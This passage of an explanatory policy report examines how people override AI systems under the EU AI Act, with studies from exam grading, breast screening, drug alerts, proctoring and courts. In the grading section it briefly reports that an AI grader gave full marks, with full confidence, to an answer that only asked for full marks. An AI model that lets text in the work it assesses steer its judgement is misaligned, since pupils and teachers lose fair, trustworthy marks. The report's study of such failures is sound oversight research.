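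She also has to make corrections within the same four hours. If each override takes two extra minutes and she makes 30, she spends an hour on the forms and has 90 seconds left to read each script. Correcting errors early in the pile therefore leaves her less time to find the rest.

She could also divide her four hours unevenly. She could mark 24 scripts in full and leave 96 unread, or take an hour to glance at all 120 for 30 seconds each and use the other three hours to mark 18 of them in full.

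AP does not name a minimum time per decision because the right amount depends on the context, but it advises organisations to test how long their reviewers need. Official checklists with workload limits could make that advice more concrete. This school could run a simple test by timing the teacher as she marks a few scripts without the machine.

### If every output gets a full check

This arithmetic raises an objection to the whole arrangement, because a teacher who reads every script as carefully as she would without the system needs the full 20 hours, plus some time to compare her marks with the machine's. The school has then paid for software that saves no time. If she reads less carefully, the school saves time but loses some of the oversight that was supposed to make the system acceptable.

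Some measurements support the objection. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI assistance lengthened a junior radiologist's median reading time from 107 to 122 seconds and a senior colleague's from 89 to 103. Where AI saves time, people may be looking less. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with no significant change in accuracy, but three seconds is little time to form an independent opinion.

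A school may still want an AI grading system that saves no time. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, recommend AI as a second reader or audit tool under the examiner's control. At one stage of India's Physics Olympiad, about 20 people mark some 350 scripts in two and a half days, often working more than 12 hours a day. A second reader could help examiners who are this tired. But a school that bought its system to save 16 hours will not save them by using it as a second reader.

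The usual reply is that people should concentrate on selected cases. Germany's breast screening programme gives some idea of how this works. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified and 99 seconds on "safety net" cases, in which the AI prompted them to reconsider an image they had judged unsuspicious. Images tagged as normal are probably easier to read anyway, so the tag may not explain the whole difference.

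The study also calculated that if nobody had read the 56.7% of images tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI. This strongly supports selective review, in a field where large patient numbers and later biopsies make it possible to check the result.

### Choosing which scripts to read

There is less evidence of this kind on exam marking, but three 2026 studies report how much work a system would pass to a person. Pathak and colleagues examined 1,898 question parts from the final Olympiad selection camp. The AI was highly confident about 1,724 of them and did not flag them for review, but on 87 of these its mark differed from the official one by more than one point. The study's rounded percentages suggest roughly 150 such disagreements in all, so more than half were in parts that no examiner would have reviewed.

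*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that marks short answers and sends an answer to the teacher when its confidence in the mark is below a chosen level. It sent the teacher 29 of 180 answers, including 9 of the 12 whose marks were off by two points or more. With a stricter setting, it caught 11 of the 12 but sent the teacher 53 answers.

In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. The system kept 62.8% of the individual marking judgements and referred the rest to a person. Kortemeyer warns that this does not mean an equal saving in time. The saving could well be smaller, because the referred work included many of the hard cases.

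Applied to the 120 scripts, these rates give very different workloads:

| Study | Share referred to a person | Scripts out of 120 | Time at ten minutes each | Large disagreements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | 9% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes | About 40% |
| Raikote and colleagues | 16% | 19 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 75% |
| Kortemeyer | 37% | 45 | 7 hours 30 minutes | Not reported |

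The comparison is only illustrative, because the systems referred single answers or parts of an exam, not whole essays. Still, it shows that the school's four hours might be enough with the second system but would be far too little with the third.

With the second system, the teacher has 50 minutes left, enough to mark five of the other 101 scripts in full. At the error rate in that study, about 8 of the 120 scripts would have a badly wrong mark. She would review 6 of those, leaving 2 among the 101. A random sample of five would include at least one of them only about one time in ten. The sample might reveal that the system is failing badly on this exam, but it will rarely catch an individual pupil's wrong mark.

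Selective review also relies on the system reporting low confidence when it is wrong. Raikote and colleagues found that confidence levels set on earlier editions of a course were too high for a new exam. To adapt the system, they used 796 of the new exam's 976 answers, all marked by teachers, before testing it on the remaining 180. A teacher who worked this way would mark 796 answers in advance and another 29 that the system referred to her, so she would avoid marking only 151. The researchers intend teachers to mark a small batch first, but this test does not show how small it can be. They also found that a poorly adapted version gave full marks, with complete confidence, to an answer that contained only a request for full marks.

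Other ways of choosing which cases a person reviews can also miss errors. In an earlier study of the Zurich exam, the system marked each script ten times and treated similar results as a sign of reliability, but it could misread the handwriting once and then repeat the same wrong mark. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) sends low scores to a person because earlier AI graders tended to be too strict. That rule would miss the typical errors of the Olympiad AI, which tended to be too generous. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) acknowledges that it does not yet have a systematic method for deciding when a person should step in.

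The school must also be willing to leave some marks unchecked. The AI Act does not require anyone to check every output, but the GDPR may be a problem. For the 101 pupils whose scripts the system does not refer, the system alone decides the mark unless the teacher draws their script in her sample. If the mark determines whether a pupil passes the year, the school may need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It could not count the teacher's reading of 19 scripts as human involvement in marking the rest.

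## Overriding in hospitals and clinics

A hospital might use one AI system to look for cancer in mammograms, another to write up consultations and a third to schedule operations. A doctor can probably correct the output of all three, but the AI Act is likely to guarantee this only for the mammogram system.

### Which clinical tools are high-risk

Most AI that helps doctors reach a diagnosis is high-risk because it is itself a medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software as examples. Nearly all such products are high-risk because a notified body, an independent organisation, must check them before they go on sale. Some products in Class I, the lowest risk class for devices, may not be high-risk because their makers can certify them without a notified body.

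AI can also be one part of a larger device. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats such a part as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger someone. In a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein, an AI function that stops the pump when it detects an air bubble has a safety purpose. A function that adjusts the flow to waste less of the drug does not, but it could still be a safety component because a malfunction might give the patient too much. The Commission also counts missed detections, delays and gradually worsening performance as failures.

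The Annex III list includes programs that rank patients by urgency in an emergency department and programs that sort emergency calls. Some may also be medical devices.

Software that handles appointments, bed planning or billing, or that only transcribes what doctor and patient say, will usually fall outside the high-risk class. A transcription program could become high-risk if its maker adds suggested diagnoses.

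### The dispute over device law

The AI Act relies on medical device law to classify how dangerous a device is, so a change to that classification can also change which tools the Act covers.

During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the industry associations MedTech Europe and BVMed asked for the AI Act's requirements to apply only through the Medical Devices Regulation and the related regulation on laboratory tests. The European Parliament proposed moving both regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise kept them in Section A, so manufacturers have to comply with both device law and the AI Act.

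The choice of section matters for oversight because, as the European Commission explains, the requirements for high-risk systems apply to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 of the Act apply. None of these obliges a manufacturer to design for human oversight or a hospital to assign competent overseers.

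In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law, COM(2025) 1023, that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check the AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

Supporters want to end what they call double regulation. A manufacturer of diagnostic software already has to manage risks, document its design and monitor the product after sale, and it would rather not have to prove that it meets similar requirements under two laws.

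TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies, opposes the change. Its September 2026 statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, warned against using the reform to remove medical devices from the AI Act. In December the association added that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are paid to assess medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in keeping those checks, while manufacturers have one in avoiding them.

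The industry's argument seems stronger for the manufacturer's duties than for the hospital's. Device law mainly governs how companies design, test and monitor their products, and it has no obvious counterpart to the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Omnibus does not let the Commission limit those duties, but a move to Section B would remove them.

The reform could also shrink the high-risk class without any exemption. If device law stops requiring an outside assessment for a diagnostic program, that program no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1). An emergency triage system would probably stay high-risk because Annex III lists it separately.

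Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes. TÜV-Verband was still criticising exemptions from the AI Act that day, which suggests that the committee kept them. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text. Until they do, medical devices remain under the Act, and its high-risk rules are due to apply to them from August 2028.

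### One mammogram, from score to recall

In Germany's breast screening programme, several people can overrule an AI system before it affects a patient. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of the programme's use of Vara MG, a commercial AI system certified as a medical device.

Suppose a woman of 58 has a routine mammogram, which consists of two images of each breast. Vara MG scores the examination from 0 (not at all suspicious) to 1. One of its AI models, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, tags about 60% of examinations as "normal". Another, tuned to avoid false alarms, selects the most suspicious 1.5% for what the manufacturer calls a safety net. The system leaves the rest untagged.

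This woman's images are among the 1.5%, but the radiologist does not know that when she reads them and finds nothing suspicious. An alert then appears with the suspicious region marked, and she must accept or reject the suggestion. If she had found the images suspicious herself, she would not have seen an alert.

A second radiologist reads the same images independently, and sees the AI result only if she also uses the AI software. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The woman returns for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan, only if the suspicion remains after the conference. An AI alert therefore leads to a recall only if a radiologist accepts it and the conference then agrees. If the first radiologist wrongly rejects the alert, the second may still find the tumour.

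For this to work, the radiologist must be able to study the marked region, keep her original reading if the mark does not convince her, and report a suspicion about images the AI has tagged as normal. She also needs time. Examinations with a safety-net alert took far longer than those tagged as normal, so a site that plans its staffing around the quick cases will leave too little time for cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree.

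The hospital or screening site must provide the second reader and the conference, train the radiologists, and make sure the AI software works with the other tools they use. Integrating the software was harder than the researchers had expected. At first, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, as other viewers could, and its annotations did not display properly beside those made in other software. Some radiologists therefore used it to read the examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The system selected 3,140 examinations for an alert that no radiologist saw, because both readers of each examination had used software that did not show it.

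The manufacturer must set sensible thresholds, mark the region clearly and hold the alert back until the radiologist has reached a decision. It must also be able to detect a decline in performance and tell the site when an update changes how the system behaves. During the study Vara released ten updates, three of which changed the AI models. A radiologist who had learned the weaknesses of an earlier version could not assume that a later one shared them.

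### What radiologists did with the alerts

PRAIM covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of their two radiologists had used it, and the other 201,079 women were controls. For more than half of the AI group, only one radiologist had used it.

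| In the AI group | Safety net | "Normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI selected | 3,959 | 154,891 |
| Radiologists saw an alert | 2,233 | – |
| Radiologists changed their reading after it | 1,077 | – |
| At least one radiologist suspected cancer despite the tag | – | 8,032 |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists kept their reading after 52% of the alerts they saw and changed it after the rest. The conference then cleared about half of the women whose readings they had changed. It recalled 541 women, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. These 204 cancers made up 12% of those found in the group, and the researchers believe the programme would otherwise have missed them.

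It is much harder to say whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because some of these women may have had a cancer that showed up only later. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out. Without those results, nobody can calculate the error-catching rate or the needless-override rate for the alerts.

When radiologists overruled the "normal" tag, they recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found. If nobody had read these images, the programme would have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer. Whether that would have been better depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against a few frightening weeks and some unnecessary tests.

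The tag may also have made radiologists less attentive. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, but they found 20. However, they were just as ready to suspect cancer in both groups, sending about 5% of such examinations to the conference. The women were not assigned to groups at random, and with so few cancers the difference could be chance. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of 16, the safety net found many more cancers than that.

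After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because radiologists tended to switch viewers, more of the suspicious cases ended up in the control group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Their checks support the result, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem. Vara employees co-wrote the study.

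Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. A radiologist who accepts an alert and finds ductal carcinoma in situ has confirmed that the AI read the image correctly, but she may have started treatment the woman did not need.

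### When AI decides how many people look

The Swedish trial MASAI instead used AI assessments to decide whether one radiologist or two would read the images of each woman in the intervention group. According to the PRAIM researchers' summary, this group had a 20% higher cancer detection rate, with a confidence interval from zero to 50%, while the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Because MASAI assigned women to groups at random, its comparison is less prone to the selection problem that affected the German study.

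In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination and could disagree with the AI, but the AI had already determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. If the AI gave a cancer a low risk score and the only reader missed it, nobody else could correct the mistake. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every woman's examination, and the AI could only prompt one of them to look again.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two readers with AI. Compared with two radiologists, AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women. The studies show that a screening programme can reduce the number of people able to override the AI and still find at least as many cancers, which makes it harder to defend a second human reader on accuracy alone. They do not show which arrangement is best, because they used different AI systems and designs.

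### Alerts that doctors mostly dismiss

Doctors have far more practice at overriding prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn her about an allergy, an unusually high dose or a dangerous combination with another medicine. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts.

Many of the alerts involve no AI. The program applies a rule written by a pharmacist or a software company, for example to show a warning whenever a patient on a blood thinner is prescribed aspirin. The recitals of the AI Act exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so Article 14 will not apply to such alerts. A program that has learned from patient records to predict who will bleed would count as AI, and probably as high-risk.

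A high override rate can be a sign of good judgement. In an invented example, a doctor receives 1,000 alerts. Of these, 950 are unneeded, because the warning is irrelevant or she has already considered the risk, and 50 point to a danger she has overlooked. She dismisses 920 of the unneeded alerts and 10 of the important ones. Her override rate is 93%, and her error-catching rate, the share of unneeded alerts she dismisses, is 97%. But her needless-override rate, the share of important alerts she dismisses, is 20%, and each of those 10 dismissals could harm a patient.

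Only a review of individual patients can separate the 920 from the 10. The reviewer has to know what the doctor knew at the time, and experts may disagree about whether a drug combination was acceptable. The absence of harm does not prove that the doctor was right to dismiss the alert, because most people who take a risky combination do not bleed.

Repetition is likely one reason doctors dismiss important alerts. For example, a cardiologist may deliberately prescribe both a blood thinner and aspirin. The family doctor then gets the same useless warning every time she renews either drug. When another patient's new prescription triggers an identical warning, she may close it before noticing the patient's name.

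The number of alerts matters too. Reading 1,000 alerts properly, at ten seconds each, would take the doctor 2 hours and 47 minutes and leave less time for patients. If the hospital switched off 800 of the irrelevant alerts, the rest would take 33 minutes, and one in four would need action instead of one in 20.

But whoever chooses which 800 to remove may remove an important one by mistake. The supplier has little reason to take that risk, because people may hold it responsible if a patient is injured after it removes a warning, but are unlikely to blame it for showing one too many. Hospitals can better judge which alerts their own doctors always dismiss, and can turn those off if the software lets them change the settings and a pharmacist or doctor has time to do it.

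### Why image readings are harder to dismiss

Doctors who close a drug warning without reading it may still follow an AI system's opinion of an X-ray or mammogram, as the laboratory experiments on automation bias found. One explanation is that a doctor learns within days that most drug alerts are irrelevant to her patients, whereas a radiologist who wrongly accepts a "normal" result may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever.

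The two doctors also have different information. The prescriber may know that her patient has taken both drugs safely since 2019, a fact the rule doesn't include. The radiologist often looks at the same images as the AI, and cannot easily tell whether it has detected something real that she can't see.

Prescribers and radiologists also face different amounts of work when they accept the advice. A prescriber who heeds an alert has to find another drug or arrange extra blood tests. In PRAIM, a radiologist who accepted an alert passed the case to a conference, where colleagues would share the decision. One who rejected it took sole responsibility for a cancer that the AI might have found. This gave radiologists a reason to accept alerts, but they still rejected more than they accepted.

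The difference between prescribers and radiologists may therefore depend as much on how the software presents its output as on the medical task. Both the drug warning and the safety net interrupt a doctor who has already made a decision, and she often stands by it. The safety net interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, and about 1 in 11 of its alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, which gave radiologists a reason to keep reading them. A "normal" tag does not interrupt anyone, and while hospitals can count the alerts that doctors dismiss, they have no comparable record of radiologists looking less carefully because of the tag.

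## Overriding in schools and universities

A teacher who changes an essay's mark from 9 to 13 can usually check that decision only by asking other teachers, who may disagree, whereas a biopsy can often show whether a doctor was right to overrule an AI system. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two people marked each of 570 students' answers in a computer vision exam, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best AI grader had an average error of 1.64 points.

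The AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page, such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

### Four uses and where each one ends

The rules cover every level of education, from early childhood to adult courses, in public and private institutions. The table below includes some of the draft guidelines' examples, which are listed on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page. The last column shows systems that fall under a listed use, but Article 6(3) exempts them from being classed as high-risk.

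| Use | High-risk | Outside the listed use | Exempt under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Assessing applications, or assigning pupils to schools by address and siblings | A chatbot that explains entry requirements | Translating and indexing application files |
| Evaluating learning | Proposing grades for tests that count towards a final result | A pronunciation app for learners | Calculating a weighted average of grades |
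| Placement by level | Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Course suggestions for the student's own use | Drafting questions for an educator to ask |
| Detecting cheating in tests | Monitoring faces, keystrokes and screens during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism | Confirming a proctor's suspicion |

Whether an AI system used for grading is high-risk depends mainly on whether the mark counts. The European Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they learn. A tutoring program that makes the next exercise harder is formative and falls outside the high-risk class. A learning assistant that writes a report after each unit is high-risk if teachers are meant to use the reports when deciding final grades.

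The grade calculator is exempt because it only combines existing marks. It would probably lose the exemption if a provider built it into a system that also proposes those marks.

Another exempt tool looks for unusual patterns in teachers' past marking. In a similar example about benefits officials, the Commission assumes that such a tool does not evaluate staff performance. A head who wanted to use AI to appraise the teacher with 30 corrections would therefore need a different product, which would probably be high-risk under the Act's employment rules.

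When an AI system recommends where to place a student, the Commission expects staff to use their professional judgement and knowledge of the student to accept or override the recommendation. It still classifies these systems as high-risk because a badly designed one could misplace students. One example is a system that recommends special education placements based on IQ tests, teachers' comments, psychological reports and medical history. A teacher may know the child well but probably cannot tell whether the system misinterpreted the psychologist's report.

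The exclusion of homework is harder to defend. Because Annex III covers only cheating "during tests", providers of plagiarism checkers for take-home essays don't have to design them so that a lecturer can oversee them. Yet a student wrongly accused of copying a take-home essay can also fail the course.

### One proposed grade, from the screen to an appeal

Products differ in what they show a teacher beside the proposed grade. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes FeedbackWriter, which shows the student's essay with highlighted passages and AI-generated comments. Teaching assistants can adopt, edit or discard each comment and change the judgement on each item of the marking scheme. In a randomised trial in a large economics course, feedback given this way improved students' revisions.

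That trial concerned feedback, not final grades, but a similar screen would suit grading. Suppose the total of 9 includes 1 point out of 5 for use of evidence. The teacher finds the evidence on page 4, which the scanner blurred, and raises that item to 5. The total becomes 13, and she has checked one page instead of reassessing the whole essay. She can make the change only if the field is editable and the school permits it.

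If the teacher keeps the system's mark of 9 and the pupil appeals, the school has to answer. The AI Act gives no right of appeal against a grade, so the procedure comes from national education law or the school's own rules. Under Article 86 the pupil could also ask what part the system played. The provider can help with logs and technical documents, but it cannot explain why the teacher accepted the mark. A second teacher who sees the 9 and her colleague's approval may be influenced by them, so in a fair appeal she would first read the essay without seeing either.

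The overseer may also be someone the pupil has never met. If an examination board marks the scripts with its own AI system, the board is the deployer and its examiners are the overseers. The pupil's own teacher cannot override the mark, however well she knows the pupil's work, and can only help the pupil request a review.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Teachers in England were once in that position, though this was before the Act and outside the EU. When the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, schools told the exam boards which grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject.

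Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to calculate A-level grades, mainly from each school's results in earlier years. For larger groups, the model used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. The pupil in tenth place got roughly the grade that the school's past results predicted for tenth place. Teachers' grades counted fully only in very small groups, where past results gave too little information to predict grades.

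A teacher who expected an A and saw a C could not change the grade. Schools could appeal on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data, but not simply because they disagreed with the result. This particularly disadvantaged outstanding pupils at schools with weak past results.

Ofqual withheld an override because the teachers' grades, taken together, were much more generous than earlier years' results, and schools that could change grades freely could have raised their own. But this also meant that a teacher with good evidence about one pupil could not correct that pupil's grade. After protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades within days and gave pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, but some had already lost university places.

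Like the rule-based drug alerts, Ofqual's model might not count as AI under the Act. A system that learned from data how to award the same grades would be high-risk.

### How far teachers follow a proposed mark

Teachers seem to find it harder to correct a mark that is too low if they think an AI gave it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct.

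In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks, which on average missed the fair one by this many points:

| | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Proposal too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

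After statistical adjustment, teachers who saw the harsh mark ended up 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark when the harsh one carried the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, although the list practically gave them the answer. Some may have had their own reasons, such as wanting to reward effort in a weak exercise. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can show only the effect of the label, not how far seeing the 5 shifted their marks towards it.

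That effect is small, but it falls on the pupils who have been marked down. Appeals can correct some of these errors, since a pupil with an unfairly low mark has a reason to complain. Lenient errors have no such check, because few pupils will ask for a lower mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how competent teachers thought the AI was. This is the weakest part of the study, because the teachers rated competence after they had given their marks, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

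The same teachers were sceptical about AI grading in general. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged about −1. Many of their comments concerned information a system would not have, such as a pupil's illness or difficult home. These might be good reasons to give a pupil more time or support, but whether they justify a higher exam mark depends on the marking rules. A teacher who overrides the system on such grounds may also be departing from those rules.

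Schools can also make a system harsher themselves. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* reports that 14 of 17 open-weights models, whose files anyone can download, had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35 after a short instruction to be a "strict grader" was added. Three of them stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the problem, which further training on about 3,900 graded examples almost removed in five small models. A head of department who added such an instruction to keep standards up could cause the kind of error that the Greek teachers were slower to correct.

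How often a teacher should disagree depends on the product and the subject. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English-language tests, found that purpose-built scoring systems differed little from human raters, while general language models differed by more than one standard deviation on average. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between an AI grader and teaching assistants in university courses based on mathematical proofs, but neither result proves that the humans were right.

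Written reasons for an AI's suggestions may not help a teacher decide. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who were given reasons accepted more of the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, both when making decisions about tutoring and when reading chest images. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot in which teachers edited the AI's feedback and clarified its grades rather than treating its output as final. They valued its comments more than its scores. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many wrong grades they caught.

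Two registered experiments could answer more of the question. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* includes a group that sees no suggested grade, which the Greek experiment lacked, and was due to run from September to November 2025. *Teacher Biases and AI* varies the pupil's name to test whether access to AI reduces or increases bias in marking. No results from either appear to be public yet. Data from real exams are also missing on how often teachers change proposed marks, or how often they are right to do so.

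### A tool that confirms a proctor's suspicion

The most doubtful exemption in the draft concerns cheating. In the European Commission's example, a human proctor watching an online test notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen, or types as if copying from a hidden source. The proctor uses an AI system trained on known cases of cheating to check the suspicion. The system flags the behaviour as consistent with cheating, based on unusual keystrokes or mouse movements. The proctor then decides whether to investigate.

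The Commission treats this tool as improving the result of a completed human activity. That is hard to reconcile with its own reading of the filter. On that reading, the human must have already finished an assessment, and the AI may refine the result but not reverse it. A suspicion is only the start of an assessment, and the tool can reverse the suspicion because it can "deny" it.

The tool also appears to profile the student, which would rule out the filter. The Commission expects many AI systems used in education to involve profiling.

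The tool could also harden a false suspicion, a risk the example does not mention. Suppose a proctor suspects 20 students, of whom 5 cheated and 15 are honest. The tool confirms the suspicion for 4 of the cheats and 3 of the honest students. It clears the other 12 honest students, which helps if the proctor would otherwise have reported all 20. But the 3 honest students it flagged now face an accusation backed by a technical report, when without the tool the proctor might have dropped the suspicion after a few more minutes of watching.

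A larger share of the tool's reports will be wrong if it reacts to the same thing as the proctor. In the Commission's example, odd typing can make the proctor suspicious and then lead the tool to confirm the suspicion. If this led the tool to confirm 9 of the 15 false suspicions, 9 of its 13 reports would be about honest students. The proctor would believe she had two independent pieces of evidence, but both would be based on the same typing.

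Such a tool influences who faces an investigation, whether it mostly clears students or mostly incriminates them. Leaving the decision to the proctor does not exempt the tool, just as having a teacher confirm every mark does not exempt an essay-scoring system. If the tool were exempt, the provider would not have to design it with automation bias in mind, and the student could not use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. The final guidelines could limit the example to a tool that retrieves the recording from the moment the proctor became suspicious, without assessing it.

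A different rule already applies to software that is supposed to detect nervousness. The Act has banned emotion inference in educational institutions since February 2025, according to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, slides by Limante, a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office. The exceptions for medical and safety reasons would hardly cover exam proctoring.

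### What reviewers caught at Twente

The University of Twente in the Netherlands tested Proctorio, a proctoring product, during the pandemic. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, reports that 30 computer science students took a mock exam. The researchers asked 6 to cheat and 5 others to act nervously. Proctorio recorded each student and calculated a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles.

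Proctorio flagged none of the 30 students, 6 of whom had cheated. The reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. The student they caught had shared her screen with a friend, who gave her the answers by voice chat.

The reviewers could in principle have corrected the software's misses, but how closely they looked depended on its scores. They watched a recording in full only if it scored above 30. Between 21 and 30 they checked the peaks Proctorio had marked, and at 20 or below they made only a spot check. One student who looked up answers through a virtual machine, a simulated second computer, scored 13. The reviewers found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the highlights. Reviewers who work this way can dismiss a false alarm caused by a noisy street, but they are unlikely to find a cheat the software has missed.

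The Twente test was small, nothing was at stake for the students, and the researchers had encouraged technical tricks that many other students could not manage. The result is also several years old, so it is weak evidence about current products. According to Motherboard, a Proctorio spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines.

It also cannot show how many flags reviewers dismiss, because Proctorio flagged nobody as suspicious. That figure would have to come from real exams, and who holds it depends on who reviews the flags. If a university's own staff review them, the university is the deployer and can count the dismissals itself.

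If the proctoring firm's employees check the flagged incidents, the university probably remains the deployer, since the exam takes place under its authority. The Act does not expressly require overseers to be the deployer's own employees, but the university does have to give them authority, and this part of the arrangement can become unclear. Suppose the software flags 1,000 incidents and the firm's reviewers dismiss 900. They have overridden the system 900 times without the university's exam committee knowing. The committee receives the other 100 with a note that a person has checked them, which may make it less inclined to watch the recordings.

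A committee that nearly always follows the firm's report may have left the real decision to the firm, much as banks did with SCHUFA's scores. To find out, the university would need the firm's records of the 900 dismissed flags and its own records of the 100. Such data from real exams are missing, and the AI Act does not require universities or proctoring firms to publish any.

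## Overriding in courts

A judge who disagrees with an AI-drafted judgment usually has to do more than change the result, as a teacher does when overriding a mark. She must also write new reasons, because she has to explain her decision to the parties and the draft's reasons support the result she rejected.

Under recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges but must not replace them, and a human must make the final decision. Recitals explain a law's aims but create no duties of their own, so this one alone does not stop a court from issuing automatic judgments. A ban would have to come from other law, such as the right to a fair trial, the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions or national procedural law. Courts do not appear to be issuing automatic judgments yet. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) mentions no known case of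 fully automated decision-making without human supervision. CEPEJ, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, is an expert body of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU countries belong.

### When software assists a judge

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Either is enough, and the system need not recommend an outcome. The European Commission gives these examples in its draft guidelines:

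- a program that drafts judgments or their reasoning, including decisions in small claims;
- a program that groups similar claims, looks up how courts decided earlier ones and proposes text for the next judgment;
- a program that analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply.

Much other court software stays outside the high-risk class only as long as its function remains limited.

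| Usually not high-risk | Could be high-risk if it also |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Selects or summarises the key arguments |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Picks precedents by analysing the facts |
| Allocating cases by workload and specialisation | Assesses whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Sorting new claims by type | Recommends whether a claim is admissible |
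| Listing factual questions a finished draft leaves open | Suggests how to answer them |

Some of these boundaries will be hard to apply. The Commission treats a program that builds a timeline from the evidence as a way of organising the file. But if an email dates a delivery to 3 May and a signed receipt dates it to 9 May, the program must either show both dates or choose one, and choosing one means assessing the evidence.

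Summaries raise a similar problem, because a judge who relies on one that omits an important exception has nothing on the screen to correct. The European Commission exempts a public case-law database that summarises published judgments, but considers a system likely to be high-risk if it identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text.

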